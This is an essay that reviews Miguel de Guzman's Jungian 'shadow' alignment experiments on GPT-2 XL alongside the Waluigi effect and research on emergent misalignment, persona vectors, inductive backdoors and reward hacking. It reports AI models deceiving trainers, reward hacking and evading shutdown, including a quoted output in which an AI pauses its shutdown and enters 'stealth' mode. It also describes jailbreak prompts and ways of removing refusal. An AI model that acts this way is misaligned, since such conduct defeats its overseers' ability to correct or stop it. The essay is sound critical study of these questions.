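# Miguel de Guzman on the Jungian shadow and the Waluigi effect in language models

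## Jung's shadow, the Waluigi effect and how de Guzman came to use them

Miguel de Guzman is an independent researcher who posts about AI safety on the forum LessWrong under the names MiguelDev and whitehatStoic. He believes that language models absorb harmful characters from the human writing they learn from, and that training should teach a model to recognise and control those characters instead of hiding them. His explanation draws on the shadow, a concept of the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung (1875–1961), and the Waluigi effect, a 2023 hypothesis about why well-behaved chatbots flip into their opposites.

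De Guzman describes his work on his site as experiments with "datasets that capture psychology". He aims to make AI systems corrigible, meaning that they accept correction or shutdown. He stated his thesis most strongly in a 2024 post, *RLLMv7 shadow integration theory tests and results*, which argues that all safety training should include the understanding that knowledge of harm is necessary, and that bad actors can exploit any system that lacks it.

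### Jung's shadow

For Jung, the shadow is the set of traits a person disowns. For example, a man might pride himself on never losing his temper. As a boy he learned that his parents withdrew their affection when he got angry, and he came to think of anger as something other people have. He finds a blunt colleague unbearable. About once a year he explodes over something trivial, and afterwards he says he wasn't himself. A Jungian would say that the anger was always his, and that disowning it only stopped him from noticing it coming. Integration starts when he admits the anger is his. He can then feel it rise and decide how to respond, perhaps by doing nothing or by saying a firm "no" that he could never manage before.

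Perlego's study guide to the shadow lists it as one of Jung's four major archetypes and the one he thought easiest to experience. An archetype is an inherited pattern, such as the hero, the mother or the trickster, that shapes how people everywhere imagine and react. Jung placed the archetypes in a "collective unconscious", a layer of mind that all humans share. Individuation is his name for the lifelong work of becoming a whole and distinct person by bringing unconscious material into awareness. That work begins with the shadow. In a passage quoted in *The Four-Archetype Werkmotif*, a web essay on shadow work, Jung wrote that its integration "marks the first stage in the analytic process".

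Casement (2020), in *The Handbook of Jungian Psychology*, distinguishes two shadows in Jung. The personal shadow varies with culture and period because what people find acceptable varies. The archetypal shadow belongs to the collective unconscious, and Jung equated it with evil. De Guzman's usage is closer to the archetypal shadow, since a language model has no childhood in which to disown anything. He uses "shadow" to mean the harmful patterns a model has picked up from the writing of millions of people.

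His idea of integration is also narrower than Jung's. *The Shadow Self*, a web note on therapy, excerpts "On the Psychology of the Unconscious", in which Jung wrote that uniting with the shadow means saying yes to instinct and warned that ascetic Christian morality risked disorganising the human animal. De Guzman keeps the admission that one is capable of harm but emphasises only the self-control that should follow. That seems the sensible part to keep for a chatbot, which shouldn't embrace everything it absorbed from the internet.

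### Language models and the Waluigi effect

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is in a given text. In pretraining, developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. De Guzman's main test subject is GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It is attractive because one person can retrain it on modest hardware, though it is tiny and weak by the standards of 2026. It predates chat assistants, and OpenAI did not train it to behave like one, so without further training it just continues whatever text it gets.

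The Waluigi effect is the hypothesis that after trainers give a model a desirable trait, it becomes easier to bring out the exact opposite trait. The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, where Luigi is a mild hero and Waluigi is his spiteful inversion. Nardo (2023) opened *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* with Jung's line that the shadow grows "blacker and denser" the less a person consciously lives it.

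This idea assumes that a model trained on internet text can continue a text in the voice of any character who might have written it. Prompts and fine-tuning make some of these characters, or personas, more probable and others less so. On this view, a chatbot is at any moment a weighted mixture of every persona that fits the text so far. The persona the trainers wanted is called the Luigi, and its opposite is the Waluigi.

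Nardo's example is a prompt containing a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants. Bob loudly agrees and adds that a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot. The model must then continue as Bob. Nardo gives three reasons to expect a croissant-lover in the mixture, and describes them as one explanation in three forms.

The first is that rules tend to appear where people break them. Someone who found this dialogue in a novel would suspect that an oppressive regime controls what people eat for breakfast and that Bob secretly opposes it. Likewise, a forum banner that forbids talk of pink elephants is decent evidence that people there talk about them. A model that predicts text well will learn that such rules and violations tend to occur together.

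The next argument is about description length. A persona is a list of traits, each with a sign, such as plus for polite and minus for deceitful. The traits are complicated concepts, but the signs take very little information to specify. Suppose the model has to pick out ten traits from a stock of a million. Each pick takes about 20 bits of information, so the Luigi takes about 200 bits, plus ten for the signs. Getting from there to the Waluigi takes at most ten more bits, because only the signs change. So once the trainers have specified the Luigi, the Waluigi takes little extra information. In symbols, K(Waluigi | Luigi) is far smaller than K(Waluigi), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of a thing.

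The third reason is that stories pair heroes with villains. In *101 Dalmatians* the audience first meets Roger and Anita, who love dogs and live simply. From them, a viewer could partly predict the villain, Cruella De Vil, who hates dogs and wants furs and money.

The second of the three arguments is weaker than it looks for ordinary traits. Nardo suspects that a better measure is how improbable the persona is under the model's own expectations. By that measure, a rude persona was already fairly probable before anyone trained the model to be polite, so the training may not have made it any easier to specify. Opposites are also less well defined than the argument implies, since the opposite of a man who hates croissants could be one who loves them or one who never thinks about them. The other two arguments are claims about what human text contains. They must be true to some degree, though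 text also contains many rules that people simply follow.

LessWrong's reference page, *Waluigi Effect*, uses a looser definition, in which users can easily prompt a chatbot to switch to a diametrically opposite personality. A single chatbot that switches is enough to support this version, while supporting Nardo's requires testing the same model before and after training and finding more switching afterward.

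### Does a Waluigi stay?

Nardo added a conjecture, labelled as tentative, that a chatbot that slips into the Waluigi tends to stay there. Nardo argued that someone who secretly loves croissants will still criticize them most of the time, so criticism is only weak evidence against a secret love of them. But a single remark in praise of croissants rules out a sincere croissant-hater, who would never make one.

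As an invented example, suppose there is a 90% chance that Bob is sincere and a 10% chance that he is pretending, and that a pretender slips once in twenty replies.

- After 20 loyal replies in a row, the probability that he is pretending has drifted down from 10% to just under 4%.
- After a single reply in praise of croissants, it is 100%, and no later loyalty brings it down.

So the asymmetry is real, but Nardo's conclusion that a long enough conversation will end in collapse doesn't follow from the numbers. If Bob was one man or the other from the start, the chance that he ever slips can't exceed the 10% chance that he was pretending. Eventual collapse requires the further assumption that a sincere character can also turn. Characters in fiction do turn, but they also turn back, and a story about a villain who reforms is the sort of text that would let a model stop playing the Waluigi.

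The available observations came from Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. In the conversations Nardo cites, Sydney went from polite to hostile and never became polite again. This is weak evidence, because the conversations came from a collection of the chatbot behaving badly, which was less likely to include an exchange in which it calmed down after one sharp remark.

Nardo also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters score a model's answers and training favours the high-scoring ones, would not remove a deceptive Waluigi. A Waluigi pretending to be the Luigi gives the approved answers when graded, so training favours both. This part of the post is the closest to Jung, because it describes how pressure on outward behaviour leaves the unwanted character in place but hidden.

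### From archetypes to shadow stories

De Guzman published his first Jungian post, *Research proposal*, on 5 March 2023, two days after Nardo's post. He had submitted it to the AI Alignment Awards contest. The proposal addresses goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that works in training and then competently pursues the wrong thing somewhere new. De Guzman makes three main claims. The first is that people recognise intentions through subconscious patterns, so developers should train AI on "archetypal data". The second is that stories are more universal in human thought than goals, and that systems that run on goals and rewards will keep producing the same failures. The third is that a model built around values could act as a moral compass for AI systems. He lists several limitations, including the need to hire Jungian scholars to define archetypal data and evaluate the results.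 The same month, he asked LessWrong's readers why Jung was not popular in alignment research.

In late April, *GPT-2 shuts down itself 386 times post fine-tuning* introduced his experiment with Archetypal Transfer Learning (ATL), which fine-tunes a model on many stories that repeat one pattern. He used an OpenAI model to generate 549 stories about an AI called Guardian, which helps people and promises to shut itself down with the phrase "activate Oath" if it becomes too smart for humans. After training on these stories, GPT-2-medium, which is smaller than GPT-2 XL, produced the shutdown response in 386 of 1,000 trials. GPT-2 XL's rate was 57.33%, according to LessWrong's *Archetypal Transfer Learning*, a reference page that de Guzman last edited in July 2023.

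A commenter doubted that this would hold in larger models. The commenter predicted that a smarter model would work out when it was being tested, say "shutdown" as Guardian, and play some other persona the rest of the time. Such a model would be like the pretender Nardo described. De Guzman answered that he expected larger models to make the job easier and would try them when he could afford the equipment.

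In a footnote to the same post, de Guzman says he had found that traditional Jungian archetypes would not get a model to shut itself down willingly. They made GPT-2 tell depressing or motivational stories every time, he reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Miguel. He therefore made up five patterns of his own, among them "compassionate superintelligence" and a "sacrificial" archetype.

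At this stage he wanted clean data. He wrote in the comments that he would not build an aligned system on random text from 4chan, Reddit and social media, and that books, papers and long discussions were better records of human thinking. Within six months his view had changed considerably. In September 2023 he reported an experiment on the shadow in GPT-2 XL, and on 12 October he posted an argument that harmful text in the training data can be useful. An undated model card from the same line of work, *Model Card for GPT-2XL "Individuated"*, describes training on stories about Jung's shadow, anima (the inner feminine figure) and animus (the inner masculine figure). *GPT-2 XL's capacity for coherence and ontology clustering* followed on 30 October and described an ATL model that answered as a persona named "Aligned AI" and produced recurring mythological themes nobody had asked for.

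De Guzman's next method was Reinforcement Learning using Layered Morphology (RLLM), whose write-up is dated 1 December 2023 in *Research*, the index of posts on his site. RLLM fine-tunes a model on a fixed sequence of datasets, one pattern each, and despite its name uses no reward signal. The runs he reported in February and March 2024 begin or continue with stories of an AI that turns evil and then learns to control itself. He credits those stories with much of the model's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model drop its trained restraint. The index continues to February 2026, with a collaborative paper on training an "honest persona" to review a model's answers.

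### Does any of this need Jung?

The first objection came from a commenter on the proposal, who compared the project to building a bridge out of jello and asked whether Jungian archetypes were too squishy and malleable for a safety-critical system. The commenter also wanted quick sanity checks, so that a bad idea could fail early. De Guzman replied that the proposal described a key difference between how Jung and alignment researchers understood human pattern recognition, and that testing would follow once the research had approval. He ran tests within two months, which answers the request for checks. The objection that archetypes are too malleable still stands, and his own footnote strengthens it by showing that when the traditional archetypes didn't work, he could replace them with new ones and still call them archetypes.

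The replies to his question about Jung's unpopularity were harsher. One reader granted that unconscious drives are well-established psychology but called the collective unconscious unfalsifiable, and asked what it predicts that a theory without it does not. Another said that nobody knows how to turn Jung's ideas into mathematics or apply them to non-human systems, and saw no reason to start from Jung rather than any other thinker about the mind. De Guzman replied that Jung's theories had helped him in business to spot fraud and to judge how prone workers were to error. He also pointed to the strange stories that an OpenAI model produced from certain odd tokens as a case for Jungian analysis, but he did not name a prediction in either answer.

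Outside the forum, Jung's reputation is mixed. The essay *Long in the shadow of Freud*, on a University of Melbourne site, acknowledges that many people now find the collective unconscious obscure and mystical, but it credits individuation with anticipating later evidence that personality keeps changing through adulthood. In *Demystifying Jung's "Archetypes" with Embodied Cognition*, Goodwyn (2024) blames mainstream psychology's separation of mind from body for the long resistance to archetypes, but accepts that the theory stayed within psychoanalytic circles for decades.

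De Guzman argues in *RLLMv7 shadow integration theory tests and results* that the controversy over Jung doesn't matter much, because using harmful knowledge to recognise danger is rational enough to be worth testing. That is right for most of his work after 2023. Training bank tellers on forged notes requires no Jungian theory, and the patterns that a language model shares with humanity come from its training text rather than a collective unconscious. *Is suppressing AI anti-patterns making them more dangerous*, a LessWrong post by another writer, shows that the idea requires little of Jung. It makes two predictions that experiments could disprove: in a model trained on "shadow-integrated" data, a jailbreak that activates a harmful pattern will also activate the circuits that recognise it as harmful, and jailbreaks will therefore work less often.

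The March 2023 proposal, by contrast, relies on Jung's psychology. If people do not actually think in archetypes, there is no special reason to prefer archetypal data to other well-made stories. The expectation that a neural network will benefit from meeting the shadow first and integrating it second, as a patient does, also depends on Jung being right, even if only by luck. If he was wrong, the order might still matter, but the evidence would have to come from the training runs alone.

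The two ideas de Guzman borrows also conflict. On Jung's account, the danger comes from disowning the dark character, so acknowledging it should help. On Nardo's account, the text determines which characters are likely, so many stories about an AI that turns evil would make an evil character likely. Neither theory can predict whether the recovery at the end of each story outweighs the turn to evil in the middle.

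## The claim that models learn a shadow from human text

De Guzman claims that a network that learns to predict human writing has to store the patterns of the cruel and deceitful characters in that writing, and that a prompt can call up those patterns even after developers have trained the model to be polite.

De Guzman published his first experiment on the idea, *The Shadow Archetype in GPT-2XL: Results and Implications for Natural Abstractions*, on 6 September 2023. In comments that month, he asked whether the inner conflict Jung described in people had passed into language models along with human data. He withheld the training method, so nobody else can repeat the experiment or work out how much of the model's shadow came from his own stories. In October, he wrote in a footnote that the world was too unstable for him to publish such potent techniques.

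### What passes from people to models

De Guzman gives his fullest account of what models inherit from humans in *GPT-2 XL's capacity for coherence and ontology clustering*. The account starts with reptiles, which have thirst, hunger, predation, survival and sex. Primates add violence and tools, early humans add language, war and slavery, and modern humans add physics, art and TikTok. The AI receives much the same list as "tokenized concepts" (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads). He roughly estimates that the human brain took 245 million years to acquire these concepts and that a model takes a year at most.

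A model can learn the concept of an angry man, including how he talks, without having anything to be angry about. Jung described a conflict between a person's drives and his picture of himself, and text contains only the record of such conflicts. So the data could teach a model many villainous characters without giving it any inner conflict.

De Guzman also suggested that fine-tuning reshapes and redistributes learned patterns instead of erasing them. He compared this to entropy and said that every pattern must go somewhere. As evidence, he noted that the model's file stayed at 6,230,624,769 bytes after training. But file size isn't evidence for this, because GPT-2 XL has about 1.56 billion parameters at four bytes each, which comes to about 6.23 billion bytes whatever their values. A copy filled with random numbers would be the same size and contain no learned patterns. He was puzzled that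 the file had shrunk after the first training run, but the software had probably stopped saving some auxiliary data.

After a long, dutiful answer about study habits, the model sometimes continued into apocalyptic prose. In one of these endings, a voice called Algorithmic Intelligence offers to be the user's servant, "transcending all ethical boundaries". Another mentions Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monster, and Alduin, the dragon from the video game *Skyrim*. De Guzman believes that recurring themes such as Deus Ex and a machine god named Algos act as "repositories for misaligned data", where the model has gathered good and bad patterns and made them easier to manage.

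Cthulhu and Alduin very likely came from the web pages in GPT-2 XL's original training data, which fits his story well. There is much less evidence for the idea of repositories. He says that the fine-tuning data contained the phrase "AI Algorithm" and that its opening stages described the shadow and chaos, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on those stories talks about algorithms and chaos. He questioned Algos with a prompt that began "Deus Ex Machina, God of the machines Algos", so answers about machine gods aren't surprising either. Showing that the model had reorganised its knowledge around these themes would require measurements inside the network, and he made none that bear on this.

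### Tests on larger models

Large AI companies now describe models in similar terms. In the persona selection model, which Anthropic described in 2026, a model learns during pretraining to simulate the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. Post-training, the later work that turns the model into a product, refines one persona, the Assistant. Anthropic's *assistant axis* article lists heroes and villains among the characters a model learns to play.

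That theory is de Guzman's account without the Jungian element. It treats villains as some of the many characters a model can portray, and nothing in it implies that they grow stronger when trainers exclude them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the text is responsible by changing only the text. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with different amounts of writing about AI behavior. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

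This experiment strongly supports the claim that models learn bad behaviour from their training text. But the documents were about AI, so the result is narrower than de Guzman's claim. Descriptions of AI are an obvious source of behaviour for a model that calls itself an AI. The experiment doesn't show that histories of slavery have the same effect.

Hu and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a related result in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by overwriting the tests that check a program. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents that discussed whether Claude, Anthropic's model, tends to do this. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but models trained on documents saying that Claude cheats became more likely to cheat. Further training of the kind Anthropic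 uses for its products eliminated the most severe behaviour, which suggests that a character learned from text can be fairly weak.

Evidence that a harmful character can emerge as a whole comes from a different sort of experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on that set.

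Insecure code contains no instructions for enslaving anyone, so the model must have had that material already. The researchers also trained a model on the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. The difference seems to have been what the code implied about the assistant's character. An assistant who sabotages a trusting user is probably malicious in other ways, and the model had learned from human text what malicious characters say.

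Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied such models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features before and after the bad fine-tuning and found that one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, controlled the misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it in an aligned model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. In the pretraining data, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

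This is about the closest anyone has come to finding the shadow de Guzman describes. It connects bad behaviour in a finished chatbot to villains in its training text, and the link is causal, since changing the feature changes the behaviour. The same researchers found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, which fits de Guzman's view that training mostly changes which patterns are active. But this result counts against the idea that a model must work through its shadow to become safe, because the fine-tuning didn't involve doing so.

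Betley and colleagues also found that their misaligned model, trained on insecure code, behaved differently from a jailbroken one. Another model they trained to comply with harmful requests did so more readily than the insecure-code model but gave fewer misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. De Guzman tends to treat a successful jailbreak as the shadow coming out, but the model may often just be following the prompt.

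None of this shows that training a model to be good makes the bad version easier to reach, which is what Nardo claimed in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. Betley and colleagues trained for bad behaviour and got more of it. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a later paper by Betley and others, comes closest to testing Nardo's claim directly. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator, the robot that protects people in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of the bad Terminator.

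Training only on good behaviour therefore produced a model that a single cue could switch to the opposite behaviour. This is a real Waluigi, but it's an easy case because the model had already learned about both the good and bad versions of the robot from the films, whereas an assistant called Aligned AI has no well-known evil version.

De Guzman's own results contain a small test that he didn't present as one. In *GPT2XL_RLLMv3 vs. BetterDAN, AI Machiavelli & Oppo Jailbreaks* (2024), the Oppo prompt tells the model to say the exact opposite of what Aligned AI would say, while the other two prompts ask for an unrestricted or amoral chatbot. If the training had made the opposite persona especially easy to elicit, Oppo should have worked best. But the model resisted Oppo 67.6% of the time, which falls between the rates for the other two prompts (68.8% and 67%). The prompts differ in too many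 ways for this to be strong evidence.

### Is the shadow a natural abstraction?

The subtitle of the September 2023 post ties the shadow to a hypothesis of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It has three parts:

- The physical world abstracts well, so a short summary of a system usually contains everything about it that matters far away.
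- These summaries are the concepts that people use in daily life.
- A wide variety of minds and learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones.

A gas is the standard example. It has an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on anything far away requires little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. If X is the full detail of the system, Y is something far away and f(X) is this summary, then P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)).

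The hypothesis matters for safety because a system that shares human concepts would be easier to instruct and inspect. If the shadow were a natural abstraction, every capable AI would have some version of it, whatever its developers trained it on.

Part of the claim is plausible. A reader who learns in chapter two that a character is malicious can predict a good deal about chapter twenty. Malice is therefore a useful summary of a character, at least in stories, and the emergent misalignment results suggest that large models use something like it. It may well be useful outside stories too, because any creature that lives among others has to work out which of them will hurt it.

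But Jung's shadow is more specific than malice, because it is a disowned part of the same person and grows less dangerous with acceptance. This pattern could be a deep fact about minds, or it could be a plot that people like, found in *Jekyll and Hyde*, *Star Wars* and many self-help books. GPT-2 XL learned from human web pages, so it would produce a coherent shadow in either case. De Guzman then trained it further on material he chose, so its output can't even show that it had learned the concept before that training.

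Testing more language models doesn't solve this. If a dozen models from different companies all had a shadow, that would show that different networks extract the same thing from human text, but they were all trained on much the same text. There is also reason to be cautious about single results in general. In *E.G. Blee-Goldman's Shortform*, Blee-Goldman asked what a new paper implied about whether AI systems think in alien concepts. A commenter addressed as John replied that the paper was evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis only in a technical sense, and that in practice the right way to think about such a paper is that "it's probably irrelevant".

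Better evidence would come from learners that haven't read human stories. For example, researchers could train agents from scratch in a simulated world where some of the other agents cooperate and some betray their partners. If the agents developed an internal feature for treachery that played the same role as the toxic persona feature in language models, malice would look like a natural abstraction. Evidence for the shadow would also require the agents to represent treachery as a disowned part of an otherwise cooperative agent, without anyone having built that into the world.

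A cheaper test would be to pretrain two language models on the same data, except with stories of divided characters removed for the second. If the second model still treated good characters as having a hidden dark side, the convention couldn't be the whole explanation. But removing every trace of such a common plot would be hard, so the result would be easier to interpret if the second model showed no shadow than if it showed one.

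### Where a Waluigi sits in the network

If a model has a Waluigi, it must be somewhere in the parameters. De Guzman and a commenter on the 2024 jailbreak post argued about where it would be.

The commenter found it odd that jailbreaks don't seem to undo RLHF, the training on human ratings. When GPT-4 was new, one side effect of RLHF was a strong tendency to rhyme. Under a popular jailbreak, GPT-4 still rhymed when the commenter asked for a poem without rhymes, admitted the mistake when told, and then rhymed again. A model that had returned to its state before RLHF would have continued random web text. The commenter concluded that the assistant was still there and that the jailbreak had merely reversed it, from obnoxiously helpful to obnoxiously harmful. On this view the change is small, so a researcher could presumably find "the very small number of parameters" responsible for it.

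De Guzman disagreed because he thought personas were so common in training text that harmful patterns must be spread throughout the network, much as ethical values are. He argued that every input passes through every layer and that each layer can shape the output towards a Luigi or a Waluigi. He offered measurements of how far the word "AI" and a sentence about a quick brown fox "travelled" through GPT-2 Large. He also said that his own method trains the whole network, leaving "no room for misalignment to occur", and that this could explain the model's resistance to jailbreaks. His worry, stated in the post itself, was that if even 2% of the weights stayed unaligned, they might gradually subvert the other 98%.

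The commenter agreed that the whole network influences the output, but replied that the difference between two personas could still be very simple. Training every weight changes the important ones along with the rest, so its success doesn't show how many were important. The commenter gave the example of a "grandmother neuron", a single brain cell that stores the memory of one's grandmother. A surgeon could remove the memory by deleting that cell, but a blow to the head would also work, wherever the memory was stored.

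This reply is correct, and it refutes the argument from RLLM. The travel measurements have the same problem, since a sentence about a fox also goes through every layer. De Guzman answered that a personality, unlike a memory, is supported by the whole network, and compared it to the split identities of patients whose brain hemispheres were surgically separated. This answer restates his view without giving a new reason for it.

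Later research mostly supports the commenter. The reasons involve "directions" inside the network. At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, 1,600 for each token in GPT-2 XL. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list. If a trait is linear, a researcher can measure it by checking how much of its pattern is present, and increase it by adding more of the pattern.

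Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found such directions for evil, sycophancy and making things up in *Persona Vectors*. They prompted two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer questions with and without a trait, and averaged the internal activity in each case. The persona vector is the difference between the averages, v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it), where h is the internal activity as a list of numbers. Adding a multiple of the evil vector while a model writes makes its answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on flawed data, movement along v correlated with the change in behaviour, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

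Refusal works similarly. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, removing a single direction makes the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

Very small changes to the weights can also make a model misaligned. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) made a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned by training one rank-1 adapter, an add-on that can alter a single weight matrix in only one way. This lends some support to de Guzman's fear about the 2%, since a tiny part of a network can evidently misalign the whole. But it undermines his solution, because even after a developer has adjusted every weight in a model, someone else can misalign it with one small adapter.

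De Guzman has a defence that he didn't use in the exchange. A direction is simple, but it usually runs across many neurons, and many weights in many layers contribute to it. The adapter shows that a small change is enough to make the model act as the villain. It doesn't show that the villain's vocabulary, opinions and plans are stored in that change, and they almost certainly aren't, because they draw on everything the model knows about people. The commenter's original guess about a very small number of parameters was too strong if it meant the whole character, and de Guzman's view is wrong if it means that no simple change can bring the villain out.

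The commenter also warned against concluding much from GPT-2. OpenAI built GPT-3 partly because GPT-2 wasn't capable enough for this kind of training to work well, and representations tend to become simpler and more linear as models get smarter. De Guzman replied that his projects showed GPT-2 XL to be much smarter than most people think. Even if he is right, a shadow that is diffuse in GPT-2 XL could be a single clean direction in a larger model. The method for finding persona vectors takes little enough compute that someone could use it to look for such a direction in GPT-2 XL before and after his training.

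## The remedy of integrating harmful knowledge instead of removing it

If harmful patterns run through everything a model knows about people, as de Guzman believes, then nobody can cut them out without damaging the rest. He also thinks that cutting them out would be a mistake, because a model needs them to defend itself. The argument, pieced together from his posts and comments, goes like this:

1. Some people will always try to misuse a capable model.
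2. A model that knows nothing about harm can't recognise when someone is trying to misuse it.
3. So a model that learns only from harmless data will fail when it meets such people.
4. Knowledge of harm is dangerous on its own, so a model should learn it together with how to control it.

In a LessWrong thread about removing capabilities from models, de Guzman predicted that a model taught only harmless information would become "a rabbit, incapable of protecting itself from all sorts of predators". He also concluded in *RLLMv10 experiment* that adding more stories about harm was insufficient and that later training runs might also need stories of integration.

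Step 1 is true of any public model. Step 2 is weak because it treats all knowledge of harm alike. A bank teller who doesn't know the combination of the safe can't be talked into revealing it, however gullible he is. Similarly, a model that never learned how to make a virus more infectious can't explain how to do it. But an assistant that checks job references needs to know that people forge them, and without that knowledge it really would be a rabbit.

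Knowing about harm is also different from being inclined to do it. A model could know every insult in English and never use one, or know very little chemistry and still try to help a poisoner. The post that started the thread made a similar distinction between facts and tendencies, but de Guzman's reply applied the same argument to both.

### What counts as suppression

*The Core Claim*, an undated page on de Guzman's site, attributes his results to integration, meaning that the model understands harmful dynamics and chooses not to engage. It contrasts this with suppression through RLHF, which only trains a model to avoid harmful outputs. It argues that an attacker can get around suppression, but that an integrated model has no hidden "real self" to release.

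People use "suppression" for at least three practices:

- **Filtering** removes harmful text before pretraining, so the model never learns from it.
- **Refusal training** takes a model that has already learned from such text and teaches it to turn down harmful requests.
- **Output blocking** leaves the model as it is. A separate program reads its answers, and often the user's requests too, and stops the harmful ones.

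The prediction about rabbits applies only to filtering. A model trained to refuse has also been trained on plenty of text about harm, and its refusal training pairs harmful requests with a proper response, which is close to step 4. De Guzman's stories differ mainly in showing how an AI comes to control itself. He is right that refusal can be shallow, as the single refusal direction described earlier shows.

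With output blocking, the checking program supplies the knowledge of harm, so a product can detect an attack even if its chatbot can't. De Guzman overlooks this because he considers only the model. His argument is stronger for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the checker.

### The comparison of GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo

Before his RLLM runs, de Guzman's main evidence for keeping harmful data was a comparison he posted in October 2023. He trained GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B on the same ATL stories, with the same settings. He expected GPT-Neo to do better because it has about 1.2 billion more parameters. Its developers had pretrained it on the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of English text, while OpenAI had pretrained GPT-2 XL on WebText, its own collection of web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts.

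De Guzman prompted each model with "Result from AI Experiment:" followed by a description of a catastrophe, and counted the answers containing the shutdown phrase "activate oath". The catastrophes were a powerful AI emerging through self-improvement, an incurable virus, malfunctioning industrial robots, and an economic collapse caused by rogue trading algorithms. His percentages correspond to 75 runs per scenario.

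In the self-improvement scenario, GPT-2 XL gave the phrase in 97.33% of runs and GPT-Neo in 25.33%. In the other three scenarios, GPT-2 XL's rates were 81.33%, 62.67% and 77.33%, and GPT-Neo's were 20.00%, 24.00% and 25.33%. In total, GPT-2 XL gave the phrase in 239 of 300 runs and GPT-Neo in 71 of 300, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

De Guzman attributed the result to WebText describing the dangers of intelligence better than the Pile does. GPT-2 XL could therefore make sense of an instruction to shut down if its intelligence became a threat, while GPT-Neo could not. He wrote that the result changed his mind about including harmful data in training.

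De Guzman admitted that he hadn't looked deeply into the Pile. For WebText, he relied on OpenAI's description and a search for "harmful artificial intelligence", which turned up some good discussions. He didn't count how often either dataset discusses why AI might be dangerous. *What's In My Big Data?*, an audit of ten training datasets including the Pile, lists toxic language among their problems, but toxic language isn't the same as an explanation of AI's dangers.

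More seriously, the Pile includes OpenWebText2, a newer collection built on the same principle as WebText, so GPT-Neo had probably seen much the same kind of discussion. De Guzman could reply that the rest of the Pile diluted it. That is possible, but he gave a different explanation and didn't test this one.

The models also differ in size, architecture and length of training. Using the same settings for both doesn't make the comparison fair, because a learning rate that suits one model can be too low or too high for another. In his earlier ATL experiment, GPT-2 XL's measured rate was about 22 points below its average here, even though the pretraining data was the same, so details of the fine-tuning or the test can apparently change the rate that much.

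De Guzman counted answers that contained the phrase, regardless of what the AI did in them. In one published GPT-2 XL answer, about the virus, the AI activates the oath, pauses the shutdown and moves from "active" to "stealth" mode. This is far from what anyone would want from a shutdown mechanism, but the answer contains the phrase. In one of the GPT-Neo answers, the AI speaks the oath and ends its own existence. De Guzman commented that this AI seemed to recognise harm only after it had occurred. That is a reasonable reading, but the count doesn't measure when the AI recognises harm either.

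The experiment does show that the same stories can affect two models very differently. Testing whether text about dangerous AI was the cause would require varying that text and holding everything else fixed. Tice and colleagues did this in the pretraining experiment described earlier, and extra documents about misaligned AI made their models behave worse. They didn't test shutdown phrases, so their result isn't a direct refutation, but it suggests that more text about dangerous AI won't help by itself.

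Despite that result, a member of the team said in a LessWrong comment that they didn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because a model ignorant of misalignment would be worse at helping with alignment research and advising policymakers. They preferred adding positive examples.

### Tags or instructions

In the thread where de Guzman made his prediction about rabbits, a commenter suggested conditional pretraining as a different way to keep harmful data. Developers label good and bad text so that the model learns both and can tell them apart, then have it imitate the good text when people use it. The commenter cited *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) as pretty conclusive evidence that this works better than filtering. The commenter also proposed putting tags around harmful passages, so that developers could forbid the model from ever producing an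 opening tag.

De Guzman was open to tags, but he wanted each text to carry a "long instruction set" on how to use the knowledge in it, which he thought was closer to how people learn. He also objected that the 2023 paper had used a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, and asked for a test on a model with at least 7 billion. GPT-2 XL is also well below that size. Until someone gave a sound argument that removing all harmful data helps a model defend itself, he said, a mixture of safe and harmful data was still the ideal setup.

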